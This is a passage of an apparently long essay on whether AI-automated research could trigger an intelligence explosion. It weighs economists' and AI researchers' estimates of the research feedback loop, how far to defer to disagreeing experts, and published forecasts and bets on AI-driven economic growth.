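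The two results are compatible because Eth and Davidson were asking about a later stage, when AI does all the research. At that stage, doubling the software's efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers it can run. In Cunningham and colleagues' formula, the response of effort to capability multiplied by the response of capability to efficiency then equals one. The only remaining term is the return to research, which Cunningham and colleagues set at exactly one, on the boundary. Their negative conclusion comes entirely from AI's limited contribution so far. If that contribution kept rising until AI did everything, the outcome would depend on the return to research, a ratio that both groups took from human research.

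Eth and Davidson also considered whether a fixed supply of chips would stop the process by limiting experiments. They thought it would slow progress but not necessarily prevent an explosion, since better algorithms have reduced the compute that experiments need and AI could continue this trend. Researchers could then run more experiments on the same chips, provided they still learn as much from small models as before. If useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the latest model, growth in model size would use up the compute saved.

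In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used changes in the price of chips relative to researchers to estimate how well labour and experimental computing power substitute for each other. When chips become relatively cheaper, a laboratory that can easily replace one with the other should buy many more chips per researcher, while one that needs them in fixed proportions should hardly change its mix. Cunningham and colleagues describe the findings as inconclusive. The main difficulty is that nobody knows how much the need for experiments grows as models get larger. The answer matters because experiments and other research, rather than final training runs, used about 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024.

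Naam is much more pessimistic about the loop than either group. In September 2026 he estimated that it would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues' figures of 15 and 9 percent imply that it needs to be less than twice as strong. Their own formula gives a gap like Naam's if the inputs are less generous. Kwa's estimate of 2.5 for researchers' productivity, reduced with Greenblatt's formula and spread over 16 units, gives about 3 percent per unit, a fifth of the 15 percent threshold. A laboratory that spent a tenth of its research budget on AI workers would reach a tenth to a fifth of the threshold. So Naam's number is reasonable for someone who distrusts the surveys, while the 9 percent is close to an upper limit for the average over the period.

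Naam's evidence includes OpenAI's records of research tasks that its staff gave to AI. Over the first seven months of 2026, the models completed, without human help, 86 percent of the tasks that would take a person under 15 minutes. Naam estimates that the models had an 80 percent success rate on tasks of about 15 minutes, whereas Claude Mythos Preview reached that rate on three-hour tasks in METR's coding tests. He also cites a chart from Anthropic in which Claude collaborated on or led more than 90 percent of research tasks but completed none by itself.

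These figures are useful because they come from real work instead of tests. A project of ten steps, each with an 86 percent chance of success, would succeed only 22 percent of the time if nobody corrected the errors. But the figures are better evidence about full automation than about the strength of the feedback loop, because self-sustaining acceleration doesn't require AI to work alone. METR heard that most of the speedup at Anthropic came from AI assisting people. Naam also argued in September that there was no sign yet of faster AI progress, but METR's findings two months later weakened that argument.

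According to Noahpinion, the economics blog that published Naam's essay, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that AI progress had sped up but that each unit of progress took more research spending than the last. They also estimated an economic model and concluded that ideas in AI research were probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely.

Like Thorstad's point about easy discoveries running out, Garicano and Imas's finding can't rule out an explosion by itself, because AI might supply the extra effort. Research budgets over time show the costs but not how fast AI's contribution is growing. The finding does count against the assumption that progress will remain as cheap as it is now.

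### Tasks with checkable answers

All these estimates treat capability as one quantity, but METR's claim of a doubled pace applies only to well-specified tasks. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* reports METR's warning that it might be overstating the acceleration if progress had sped up only on tasks that a program or a language model can grade, not on messier ones. Epoch AI's fourth measure, based on a set of unusual machine-learning problems, showed no acceleration.

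Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the wider economy. The feedback loop requires only narrow capabilities. AI could become far better at mathematics, programming and making training more efficient, while improving at its usual pace in work where answers can't be judged quickly. ECI scores might then overstate how much more useful AI had become in the wider economy.

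The loop may also be limited by work that is hard to check. If training requires two equally costly processes and AI can improve only one of them, efficiency can at most double. Some improvements also have a limit. Code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast on that chip. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth to come in spurts, with AI quickly improving whatever is easy to measure and then stalling until there is progress elsewhere.

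METR has tested how much AI speeds up AI research using the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. The task suits AI very well because anybody can measure the result in minutes. According to The Decoder, METR priced human labour, AI and experiments in dollars to compare how much improvement each dollar bought.

Human contributors needed about $2,500 worth of labour for each 1 percent gain in speed. AI agents found their first improvements more cheaply, but their returns then fell much faster, and they made almost no further progress after a few thousand dollars. One explanation is that an agent quickly finds the improvements it is capable of finding, and more searching doesn't make it more capable.

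This result matters for the use of human data because Cunningham and colleagues assume that machines get the same return to research as people, and in the NanoGPT test the machines' return was worse. But the agents' curve comes from a single run on a single task. The test also measures only what more spending achieves with one model, whereas the loop also depends on better models, which might find improvements that this one could not.

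There is some evidence that models are getting better at the less checkable parts of research. Anthropic compared Claude's choices about what to do next in AI research with those of human researchers. Claude models from 2025 did better about half the time, and Mythos Preview did better 64 percent of the time. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in Noahpinion, argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where models improved enormously once developers could check their answers and give them thousands of rounds of practice. The comparison is plausible for a change that makes a training run cheaper, but less so for a new architecture, whose value may become clear only after an expensive full-scale run.

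### Data that would decide between the estimates

Laboratories already hold much of the missing information. The most useful figures would be the computing power used for each model since 2024 and how research spending is divided among staff, experiments and AI workers. These would narrow the range for the return to research and show whether AI workers account for 2 percent or 40 percent of the budget. Cunningham and colleagues also ask for the share of technical advances that AI produced.

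Other quantities need experiments, because ordinary records can't separate causes that change together.

| Quantity | Present evidence | Who did the research | What would improve the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to research | Growth of efficiency against growth of staff and chips | Almost entirely people | Recent figures on training and spending |
| Response of research effort to capability | Surveys and counts of code | People with AI assistants | Comparable teams given models one ECI unit apart |
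| Response of capability to efficiency | Test scores against computing power | Depends on how models train, not on who does research | Efficiency measured separately for small and large models |
| How well labour replaces experiments | Changes in prices | Almost entirely people | Teams given random amounts of staff and computing power |
| Returns to AI working alone | The NanoGPT speedrun | AI agents, with people for comparison | The same comparison on real training problems |

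A trial with two models would be the most direct test of the 15 percent threshold. A laboratory could assign Opus 4.7 to half its research teams and Opus 4.8 to the other half, then compare how much each half improved its algorithms in three months. A difference of 15 percent would be hard to detect with a few dozen teams, because luck greatly affects research results. With models five units apart, the expected difference at the threshold would be about a factor of two, which would be easier to detect. The laboratory would lose some progress by giving half its teams an older model, and the reluctance of developers in METR's trials to work without AI suggests that many staff would object.

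Randomly changing teams' staff and computing power would also be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest replacing some of the human staff with AI workers, or asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If managers expected little from either increase alone but much more from both together, computing power would soon limit progress at a laboratory with a fixed supply of chips, however many AI researchers it could run. Their answers would still be opinions, but informed ones, because the managers decide how to divide the budget.

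## How much a profession's judgement should count

Laboratories have not run the experiments that would show how strong the feedback loop is, so people who can't judge the models themselves still have to decide whom to believe. How much an expert's opinion should count depends on how the expert formed it. In 2008 Hanson wanted readers to trust growth economists, and Yudkowsky answered that those economists knew only about humans.

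### Arguments and authority

A year before the debate, Yudkowsky set out his general view in *Argument Screens Off Authority*. He imagines a famous geologist and a teenage delinquent who each make a surprising claim about rocks. Most people would believe the geologist. But if both then present full technical cases that are equally good, with references that check out, the geologist's fame adds very little, because it mattered mainly as a sign that good reasons existed.

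Statisticians call this screening off. In Yudkowsky's example, a sprinkler runs for 10 percent of the night, and the pavement is slippery for 90 percent of the time it runs. Somebody who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery pavement at 9 percent. Somebody who knows that the sprinkler is running should say 90 percent, and learning that it is also night changes nothing. In the same way, the truth affects an expert's opinion only through the evidence and arguments, so for a person who knows all of them:

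P(claim is true | arguments and expert's opinion) = P(claim is true | arguments)

Yudkowsky admits that in practice nobody can entirely ignore authority. A good expert is more likely to know of counterevidence that an argument leaves out, and judging a single step of it may take intuitions that come only from decades of work. In a comment he warns against applying his advice to global warming, where so many observations matter that people who check them for themselves will do even worse than people who choose an authority to trust.

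The first commenter (presumably Hanson, since the reply opens with "Robin") objected that full technical cases are rare, and so are audiences able to follow them. The arguments people present are also often a small part of what convinced them. Hanson relied on this limit in 2008, when he said most readers could not tell which model was better vetted. Professionals also know things nobody has written down. An economist who has watched many models fail may rightly distrust an assumption without being able to list the failures.

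The limit matters less for explosion models than for climate science. Their basic equations fit on a page, and any reader who knows calculus can check that dS/dt = kS² makes S infinite in finite time, so an economist's standing adds nothing to that step. It counts for more on the claim that research output depends on labour in the way the equation assumes, because few outsiders have read the evidence.

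### Goldman's five tests

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree. He lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might use:

1. the arguments that each expert gives;
2. the number of other experts on each side;
3. credentials, and other experts' ratings;
4. interests and biases;
5. track records.

Novices can learn something even from arguments they can't assess. If one expert has an answer to every objection and the other repeatedly has none, the first probably knows more. Goldman warns that this test is delicate, since a skilled debater can look well informed.

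He thinks track records may be the best evidence. Few people can predict an eclipse, but anyone can see one happen and check who predicted it. Nobody has a record of forecasting intelligence explosions, though economists and AI researchers have records on nearer questions.

Credentials are less useful here than they seem. Goldman treats them as a form of agreement, because established experts certify trainees who have mastered the methods and facts those experts consider fundamental. A doctorate in economics is therefore good evidence that its holder can apply the profession's standards, but not that those standards work for machines, which is the point in dispute.

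### Regular environments and quick feedback

Yudkowsky predicted that the vast majority of economists would respond to his model of uploaded engineers, and to Hanson's model of machine workers, with "Naaaah". If he was right, their reaction counted against the model Hanson recommended as well as the one Hanson criticised. But their reaction would have been an intuition, and some professionals' intuitions are much better than others'.

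In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein tried to identify when such intuitions deserve trust. Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of judgement, and Klein had studied how fire commanders make good decisions in seconds. They had expected to disagree, but both accepted two conditions. The environment has to be regular enough to offer reliable cues, and the expert needs long practice with quick, clear feedback. The expert's confidence is not a reliable guide to whether an intuition is sound.

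In one of their examples, nurses in intensive care units for newborns could often tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it. At first the nurses could not explain how. Researchers who questioned them about particular cases found a range of cues, some of them missing from the medical literature and a few the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. This is good evidence that unwritten knowledge exists, but also that it may not carry over, since a nurse with thirty years' experience of adult patients could have confidently misread those cues.

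Kahneman and Klein also found that most professionals are skilled at some of their tasks and not at others. Auditors may be good at checking accounts receivable and much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Growth economists get fairly quick feedback on whether a derivation is correct and whether a model fits existing data. But an economist who forecasts growth over fifty years will see at most one result in a career. Journal referees respond sooner, but an economist learns from them which models other economists accept. Their acceptance is a good guide to the truth only where referees have corrected their views in response to data, as they did when research effort rose sharply without a matching rise in growth rates.

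AI researchers can often learn within days whether a change to a training method helped, which helps them develop good judgement about that part of their work. They have had no such feedback about what happens when AI does all the research. Even their impressions of the AI tools they use can mislead them. METR found that developers who thought AI had sped them up had in fact slowed down.

Neither profession therefore meets Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trusting intuition about an intelligence explosion, since nobody has observed one. This is a reason to discount gut reactions from both professions, including enthusiastic ones, but it does not discredit their calculations. Fermi predicted a self-sustaining chain reaction from measurements and a theory before he had seen one. Similarly, an economist's measurement of the return to research can be useful even if the economist has never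 lived through an intelligence explosion.

### What a rejection is worth

Some invented numbers show how much depends on where a profession's standards came from. Suppose that before hearing from any economist, a reader thinks there is a 30 percent chance that explosion models are sound, in the sense that their main relationships would hold for machines. Suppose also that economists reject unsound models 90 percent of the time and sound ones 20 percent of the time. If they reject these models, the chance that the models are sound becomes:

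(0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 0.06 / 0.69, or about 9 percent

If economists formed their standards on human data, and would therefore reject even a sound model of machine research 60 percent of the time, the same rejection lowers the probability that the model is sound only to 0.18 / 0.81, or about 22 percent.

| How often economists reject sound models | Chance the models are sound, if economists reject them | Chance the models are sound, if economists accept them |
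|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 9 percent | 77 percent |
| 60 percent | 22 percent | 63 percent |
| 90 percent | 30 percent | 30 percent |

In the last row, economists reject sound and unsound models equally often, so their verdict is no evidence of whether a model is sound. Hanson's position in 2008 resembles the first row, and Yudkowsky's falls somewhere between the second and third. Neither had a way to measure the percentage in the left-hand column.

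A reader can still learn something by asking economists for their reasons. If they object that no workforce has ever grown by 50 percent a year, they are relying on how fast people can be born and educated, and the second row is closer. An objection that the model leaves out experiments applies to machines too, because experiments take time whoever runs them. Once the reader can assess the reasons directly, the economists' standing matters less.

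The second row also shows that a reluctant profession's approval is stronger evidence than its disapproval. Rejection lowers the reader's confidence by 8 percentage points, while acceptance raises it by 33. Several growth economists have since built models in which research by machines can make growth explode, which is fairly strong evidence that such models are a reasonable way to think about the question. But most of these economists accept only the form of the equations and still disagree about the values that would produce an explosion.

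### A thousand economists

Hanson appealed to thousands of specialists, whose rejections would be overwhelming evidence if each had judged independently. In the second row of the table, one rejection multiplies the odds that the models are sound by two thirds. Ten independent rejections would bring the chance below 1 percent, and a thousand would bring it close to zero.

Goldman explains why this calculation can go badly wrong. If a guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes, someone who has heard the guru learns nothing more from a follower. In general, when expert X believes a claim, agreement from expert Y adds evidence only if:

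P(Y agrees | X believes it and it is true) > P(Y agrees | X believes it and it is false)

Y can fail this test without always following X. If Y agrees with X only 40 percent of the time, but does so equally often whether X is right or wrong, Y's agreement adds no evidence that X is right.

Economists criticise one another's work, so they are not followers of this kind, but they share their training and their data. Suppose that, because of this, there is a 50 percent chance that the profession's standards rule out a sound model of machine research, in which case every economist rejects it. Otherwise, each economist independently rejects it by mistake 20 percent of the time. A single economist then rejects sound models 60 percent of the time, as before. A thousand economists will almost never all reject a sound model through separate mistakes, but there is still a 50 percent chance that they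 all reject it because of their shared standards. Even if they always rejected unsound models, their unanimous rejection would leave the chance that the models are sound at 0.15 / 0.85, or about 18 percent.

One economist's opinion lowers the reader's estimate from 30 percent to 22 percent, and the other 999 can lower it no further than 18 percent. Their agreement helps rule out one person's algebra mistake, but it doesn't test an assumption that they all learned as students. A second opinion from someone with different data, such as an engineer who runs experiments at an AI laboratory, could be worth more than those of the other 999 economists.

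Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that Goldman's principle about dependent experts is not true in general, and that his formal argument for it rests on an illegitimate assumption. The principle does seem too strong when a listener is unsure how reliable the leader is. If people chose their leader carefully, the number of followers is some evidence that they chose well. Likewise, the fact that generations of economists kept the same standards suggests only that those standards worked in cases where economists could test them.

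### The case for deference

Hanson had a theoretical reason to take disagreement seriously. He and his colleague Tyler Cowen had examined a theorem that Robert Aumann proved in 1976. In a passage quoted by Econlib (2015), they explain that two people who reason perfectly cannot knowingly disagree if they would believe the same thing given the same information and are mutually aware of each other's opinions. Each person's opinion reflects everything they know, so each should adjust until they agree.

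Hanson and Cowen (2007), in *Are Disagreements Honest?*, suggest that real people keep disagreeing partly because each assumes that he reasons better than others, though people disapprove when someone else assumes this. Yudkowsky knew the argument, and Cowen and Hanson (2004) thank him, among many others, in an earlier draft. He and Hanson still ended their own debate without agreeing. Aumann's agreement theorem needs strong assumptions, including that both people start with the same beliefs, and the two men did not even agree on which past events resembled the arrival of AI.

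Lewis (2017), in *In defence of epistemic modesty*, argues that people should give their own conviction no more weight than that of any other equally competent person. If Adam is 80 percent sure that a tree is an oak, Beatrice is 40 percent sure, and they are equally good judges, both should settle on 60 percent. On most subjects, other people know far more than either of them, and Lewis thinks both should then defer to an idealised consensus of those experts.

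Lewis supports this with the wisdom of crowds. If individual guesses scatter around the true value, the typical error of the average of 100 guesses is a tenth that of a single guess. But this calculation requires independent errors. If each pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the average of n guesses is as accurate as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. If ρ is just 0.1, averaging a thousand guesses is about as accurate as averaging ten independent ones.

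Lewis recognises that deference can also lead to double counting. Suppose Beatrice moves to 60 percent out of respect for Adam, and Charlie, whose own estimate is 40 percent, then averages it with Adam's estimate and Beatrice's new one. He gets 60 percent, although the average of their original opinions is 53 percent, because he has counted part of Adam's opinion twice. Lewis therefore recommends that people publish the estimate they reached by themselves and use the adjusted one for their own decisions. This also answers the worry that a community of deferential people would never discover anything, because researchers can pursue an unpopular theory while admitting that it is probably wrong.

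Anyone who dismisses a body of experts has to answer Lewis's question, "How are you better?" Hanson put a similar challenge to Yudkowsky in 2008, asking what he knew that other people didn't and why, if he had such revolutionary clues, he couldn't tell them. The challenge is fair, since Yudkowsky had no more experience of self-improving machines than the economists had. But someone with relevant facts that the experts haven't considered can improve on their estimate without being a better judge overall. Yudkowsky pointed to facts about the speed and design of minds. Lewis's test for such evidence is to publish it and see whether the experts change their minds. Growth economists have since come to think explosive models are worth studying, but few have concluded that an explosion is coming.

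Yudkowsky argues in *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) that an outsider can sometimes see that experts are failing, especially when the people in charge lose nothing by being wrong and nobody who knows better can profit by correcting them. A share price is hard to beat because anyone who spots a mistake can trade on it, but nobody could make money by correcting the Bank of Japan. Yudkowsky writes that he concluded from economists' blogs that the bank's policy was costing Japan trillions of dollars. The bank later changed its leaders and its policy, and he cites real growth of 2.3 percent as confirmation.

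Yudkowsky's example of Japan is weaker than he suggests. Japan's real output had been growing in most years before the change, so one good year proves little. He also got the idea from economists, so he had chosen between experts rather than out-thought the profession. Goldman studied this problem of choosing between experts.

His point about incentives does apply to growth economics. An economist in 2008 lost nothing by ignoring machine intelligence and risked some suspicion by publishing a dramatic model of it, a risk that had worried Hanson in 1998. Economists' silence was therefore weak evidence that there was nothing to find. Lewis would answer that a plausible explanation of why experts might fail does not make an outsider more reliable. The contrarians he has watched are right more often than chance, but still wrong more often than right.

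### AI researchers as experts

Deferring to experts also requires choosing which ones. Lewis describes someone in the early 1940s asking whether bombs could be many orders of magnitude more powerful than existing ones. Specialists in explosives would generally have said no, and the physicists of the Manhattan Project would have said yes. The explosives specialists had more experience of explosions, but only chemical ones. Growth economists may be in the position of the explosives specialists, and AI researchers in that of the physicists, though the physicists had a far better theory of the nucleus than anyone has of research by machines.

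AI researchers also do worse on some of Goldman's tests. People who expect AI to change the world soon are more likely to choose a career in it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10 percent of computer scientists expect an intelligence explosion and are five times as likely as the rest to join a leading laboratory. They will then make up 36 percent of its staff, even though nobody has learned anything new. A survey of the staff would mostly reflect who had applied. Economists select themselves too, but probably not by their beliefs about AI.

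Financial interests can also bias experts. Goldman cites a study which found that 38 percent of nonprofit-funded studies of new cancer drugs reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those funded by drug companies. Employees who own shares in an AI company gain if investors believe its products will soon be far more capable. It is less clear that they gain from predicting an explosion, since frightened governments might restrict the company. Their shares therefore probably bias them towards overstating what AI can do, and only indirectly towards overstating the feedback loop. Goldman adds that a whole field competing for funds may exaggerate its evidence to outsiders, which a novice will find harder to detect than one person's interest.

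Staff at a few large laboratories do not judge independently either, because they see the same internal results and discuss them with one another. Their advantage is that these results cover AI doing research, which economists' historical data do not. When a laboratory publishes such results, outsiders can rely on the data instead of the staff's impressions, so the staff's motives matter less.

Lewis suggests splitting a question into parts and deferring to the relevant experts on each. Astronomers and rocket scientists, for example, once agreed about the acceleration needed to reach space, but astronomers were poor judges of whether anyone could produce it. For an intelligence explosion, economists are better judges of how a scarce input limits the whole process and how to estimate returns from messy data. AI researchers are better placed to say which research tasks AI can do and how much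 computing power experiments need. Neither group has special authority on whether ideas get harder to find at the same rate for machines as for people.

An expert's opinion is less informative if their training and interests would have led them to it anyway. An outsider learns more from an economist who concludes from the data that r exceeds one, or from an AI company's engineer who reports that the feedback loop is weak, than from a colleague who repeats what the profession already expected.

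## What economists and AI researchers forecast, and how past forecasts fared

Published forecasts of how much AI will add to economic growth differ by a factor of several hundred. The economist Tom Cunningham has collected many of them. According to Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026), nearly all the economists in his collection expect AI to add less than 3 percentage points a year, while the AI insiders expect much more, in some cases 30. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) puts the gap between the highest and lowest forecasts at nearly a quadrillion dollars by 2035.

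Some AI insiders suggest even faster growth. The Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas has advised people to plan for doublings of the economy in the 2030s. If a doubling took one year, growth that year would be 100 percent.

### Scenarios and predictions

Forecasters' professions explain less of this gap than they seem to. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham 2025) collects fourteen forecasts and lists the main assumptions behind twelve of them. The results depend heavily on how much work each forecaster assumes AI will do.

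The economist Daron Acemoglu gives the lowest figure. He assumes that AI could help with 20 percent of the tasks in the American economy and that firms will find it profitable to use it for 23 percent of those, or 4.6 percent of all tasks. Where firms use AI, it saves 27 percent of labour costs, and labour is a little over half of all costs. Multiplying these numbers gives a productivity gain of about 0.7 percent over ten years, or 0.07 percent a year. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula with inputs based on their own reading of the same research, and got 0.68 percent a year, nearly ten times as much.

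The formula also counts only savings on tasks that people already do. It would include the savings if AI made existing research cheaper, but not the value of any new drugs AI discovered. The economist Tyler Cowen, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Meet the world's top AI-pilled economists*, objects that Acemoglu's gains look small because he assumes AI will do nothing new.

Two of the highest growth figures come from models in which AI eventually does nearly everything. The economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh assume that machines take over all work within 20 years and get growth of about 18 percent a year. A team at Epoch AI led by Ege Erdil built a model that gives 30 percent by 2035, the highest figure in the collection. But Erdil has said he does not expect such growth within ten years. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, his median date for American growth above 5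 percent is between 2055 and 2060, which makes him about as cautious as many economists.

A scenario describes what would happen under certain assumptions, and a forecast also includes the probability that those assumptions hold. To find out whether economists and AI researchers actually disagree, someone has to ask both groups the same question.

### The same questions for everyone

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues did this for the American economy. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters (people with excellent records on earlier forecasting questions) and 401 members of the public (Wladawsky-Berger, 2026). The median respondent in every group, including the staff of AI companies, expected growth of about 2.5 percent a year. Government agencies and private forecasters typically expect 2 percent over the medium run and 1.7 percent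 over the long run.

The economists arrived at this number even though they saw, on average, a 61 percent chance of moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030, according to InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* (2026). Even moderate progress meant that AI would do by itself some work that takes skilled people days. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports that they gave the rapid scenario alone a 14 percent chance.

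Karger and colleagues then asked the economists what would happen if AI did progress rapidly. In the results reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026), they forecast growth of 3.5 percent a year by 2050, about 10 million fewer jobs, and 80 percent of wealth in the hands of the richest tenth. If an AI researcher persuaded these economists that AI was about to improve extremely fast, they would raise their growth forecast by only about one percentage point. The remaining difference between their forecast and one of 15 or 30 percent has to come from beliefs about the economy.

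Medians can also hide a disagreement. Someone who expects 2 percent growth but sees a 20 percent chance of 20 percent growth has a median forecast of 2 percent and an average of 5.6 percent. *AI's phony war?*, from Faster, Please!, concludes that the divide mostly disappears once both sides have to make forecasts, "except where it matters most".

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts in subjects including AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. One question was whether the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in a single year before 2100. In their initial forecasts, the median superforecaster gave this a 5 percent chance and the median AI expert gave it 25 percent.

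The organisers wanted the two groups to persuade each other, so they rewarded participants for explaining their reasons and for predicting what the other group would say. By the end, the superforecasters had lowered their forecast to 2.5 percent, while the AI experts' forecast was still 25 percent. The institute then recruited 22 people who disagreed about AI and had them spend 20 to 80 hours over two months learning to summarise the opposing arguments to their opponents' satisfaction. Their forecasts did not converge either.

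Matt Clancy, the economist who debated explosive growth with Tamay Besiroglu in 2023, offers a simple explanation in the Asterisk article. He thinks the arguments on both sides are weak, so people rightly stay close to their initial beliefs, which come from a lifetime of experience that has almost nothing to do with AI. The arithmetic supports his explanation. If both groups in the tournament had accepted evidence that was three times as likely if explosive growth was coming as if it was not, the superforecasters would have moved from 5 to 14 percent and the AI experts from 25 to 50. Moving the superforecasters to the experts' initial 25 percent would have required evidence more than six times as likely.

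This explains why the groups kept disagreeing, but not why the superforecasters halved their estimate after hearing the other side. They may have paid more attention to one another's forecasts than to the experts' arguments.

Economists may also be correcting their starting beliefs less than they could, because they have been slow to study AI. Two months into the covid pandemic, close to a third of the working papers from America's National Bureau of Economic Research dealt with it in some way. More than three years after ChatGPT appeared, the share on AI was rising only slowly, and even in 2024 the bureau published more papers on covid than on AI. When economists have not worked on AI's effect on growth, their forecasts mostly assume that growth will continue as before.

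### Moll and Imas on growth without double digits

That criticism does not apply to the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas, who accept the technologists' view of capability in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026). They think an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening, and they link to OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. They also grant that growth explodes in a textbook model if machines replace labour fast enough. But they consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline.

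They recommend thinking first about how much richer people will be. A country that becomes twice as rich in 15 years grows by 4.7 percent a year. At 16.6 percent a year, it would be ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30. This helps people understand what they are predicting, but it doesn't show that the prediction is false. Someone who calls a hundredfold gain absurd may only mean that nothing like it has happened before.

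Their main argument is that double-digit growth requires several conditions to hold at once. AI has to spread quickly through the whole economy, and people have to keep spending heavily on what it produces. Somebody has to buy the extra output, and firms have to invest in making it. AI cyberattacks must not destroy too much of the gain. AI also has to automate research so thoroughly that technological progress speeds up sharply.

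The point about spending is the least obvious and probably the strongest. An economy's growth rate is the average of the growth rates of its parts, weighted by what people spend on each. If people spend half their money on things AI can make, and output of those things grows by 30 percent a year while everything else grows by 2 percent, the economy grows by 16 percent. But as AI's products become cheap, people may spend a smaller share of their money on them. If that share falls to a tenth, the economy grows by only 4.8 percent, even though AI is improving as fast as before.

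Clark (2026), in *Import AI 459*, reports a study by economists at the University of Virginia, Anthropic and the Bank of Canada. The study finds that the American "AI economy" is growing by about 2,000 percent a year and tries to explain why so little of this growth appears in GDP. Moll and Imas suspect that people in the AI industry see growth like that around them every day and assume the rest of the economy will follow.

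Anthropic has published scenarios with growth of 2.4, 5.4 and 15.4 percent a year, the last with 12 percent unemployment. In *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026), the economist Diane Coyle notes that such studies calculate how much more the economy could produce but rarely cover what people would want the extra output for. The owners of AI companies could keep demand up for a while by spending their profits on more chips and factories, but they would do this only if they expected customers eventually.

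Luis Garicano holds a similar view to Moll and Imas. In *Luis Garicano on the Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (Mounk and Garicano), he says that AI is probably as big a revolution as the industrial one, but he expects much less growth than Silicon Valley does. AI could invent any number of cancer drugs, but each would need years of clinical trials. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes most of the disagreement between economists and AI optimists to weak links like these trials.

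### The case for faster growth

In 2023, Clancy and Besiroglu separated AI's capability from its effect on output by agreeing to discuss only what would follow if AI could do most or all of the tasks that people do. They defined explosive growth as at least ten times the average rate of the past century, lasting for a decade or more. They still disagreed widely, with Besiroglu putting the probability of explosive growth at 65 percent and Clancy putting it at 10 to 20 percent.

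Clancy expected "a billion little bottlenecks". Crops take a season to grow. A robot may have to learn a trade as slowly as an apprentice does, because no one has written down how to do it. Buildings need permits, many professions need licences, and audiences pay to see human performers. Some intelligence would also be wasted, for instance if rival advertisers or political parties used AI to cancel out each other's efforts.

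Besiroglu replied that a few such obstacles are not enough. He thought Clancy would have to show that AI could never do a large share of tasks, perhaps a quarter, and that even then output could rise by one or two orders of magnitude. The earlier example with code and tests, where the elasticity of substitution is one half, shows how. If AI labour is unlimited and people move to whatever tasks remain, output can rise by a factor of 1/s², where s is the share of tasks that people still do. With s at a quarter, output rises 16-fold. How fast the economy grows then depends on how long the change takes:

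| Time for AI to take over three quarters of all tasks | Average yearly growth from automation alone |
|---|---|
| 15 years | 20 percent |
| 30 years | 9.7 percent |
| 50 years | 5.7 percent |
| 100 years | 2.8 percent |

The same calculation, run backwards, gives the share of tasks that AI takes over in Moll and Imas's baseline. If the economy doubles in 15 years and other progress supplies the usual 2 percent a year, that share is only about 18 percent. This is modest for a technology whose capabilities are exploding. Moll and Imas could answer that AI labour won't be unlimited, that displaced workers won't all find useful work, or that firms will adopt AI slowly. These answers are reasonable, but they are predictions about the next 15 years that adoption data will confirm or refute.

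Clancy's best evidence was that American growth has stayed near 2 percent while machines have taken over the work of dockers, assembly workers and human calculators. Besiroglu thought past machines were a poor guide because each did one small job and forced firms to reorganise around it, whereas an AI able to do anything a person can might take over many tasks at once. He also pointed out that several East Asian economies have grown at double-digit rates. They did this partly by copying richer countries, which the United States cannot do. But they also had to build roads, factories and power stations, so physical construction does not by itself limit growth to 5 percent.

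Moll and Imas's list has a weakness too. They say double-digit growth requires all of their conditions to hold, including that AI transforms research. But if Trammell and Korinek are right that automated production could raise growth dramatically by itself, the research condition is unnecessary, and the list makes double-digit growth look less likely than it is.

Clancy, who doubted that growth models could be extended so far, added that if pure reasoning can't tell us much about a world with no precedent, then perhaps intelligence is less powerful than people suppose, and a technology that supplies more of it will change less. The argument is clever but proves little, because an intelligent machine would not have to work everything out in advance and could run experiments, as human researchers do when their theories fail.

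Several people have bet on whether explosive growth will happen. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records that Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 against $60,000 from William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen. MacAskill's side wins if American output per person rises by at least 15 percent in a year by the end of 2033, measured from its previous peak so that a rebound from a recession doesn't count. At these odds, MacAskill's side can expect to profit if the chance is above 20 percent, so they need not think such growth is likely. The economist Bryan Caplan has an older bet against explosive growth by 2043, and in Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet* he cites building permits as one reason.

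Elon Musk made a smaller claim that will be settled much sooner. In September 2026 he guessed that AI would roughly double American growth to 4 percent in 2027, according to The Tribune's *AI could double US GDP growth to 4% next year*. Growth of 4 percent would not show that an explosion was coming, since Moll and Imas expect about that much themselves. But if AI was clearly the cause, it would be hard to reconcile with Acemoglu's 0.07.

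### What became of the 2008 predictions

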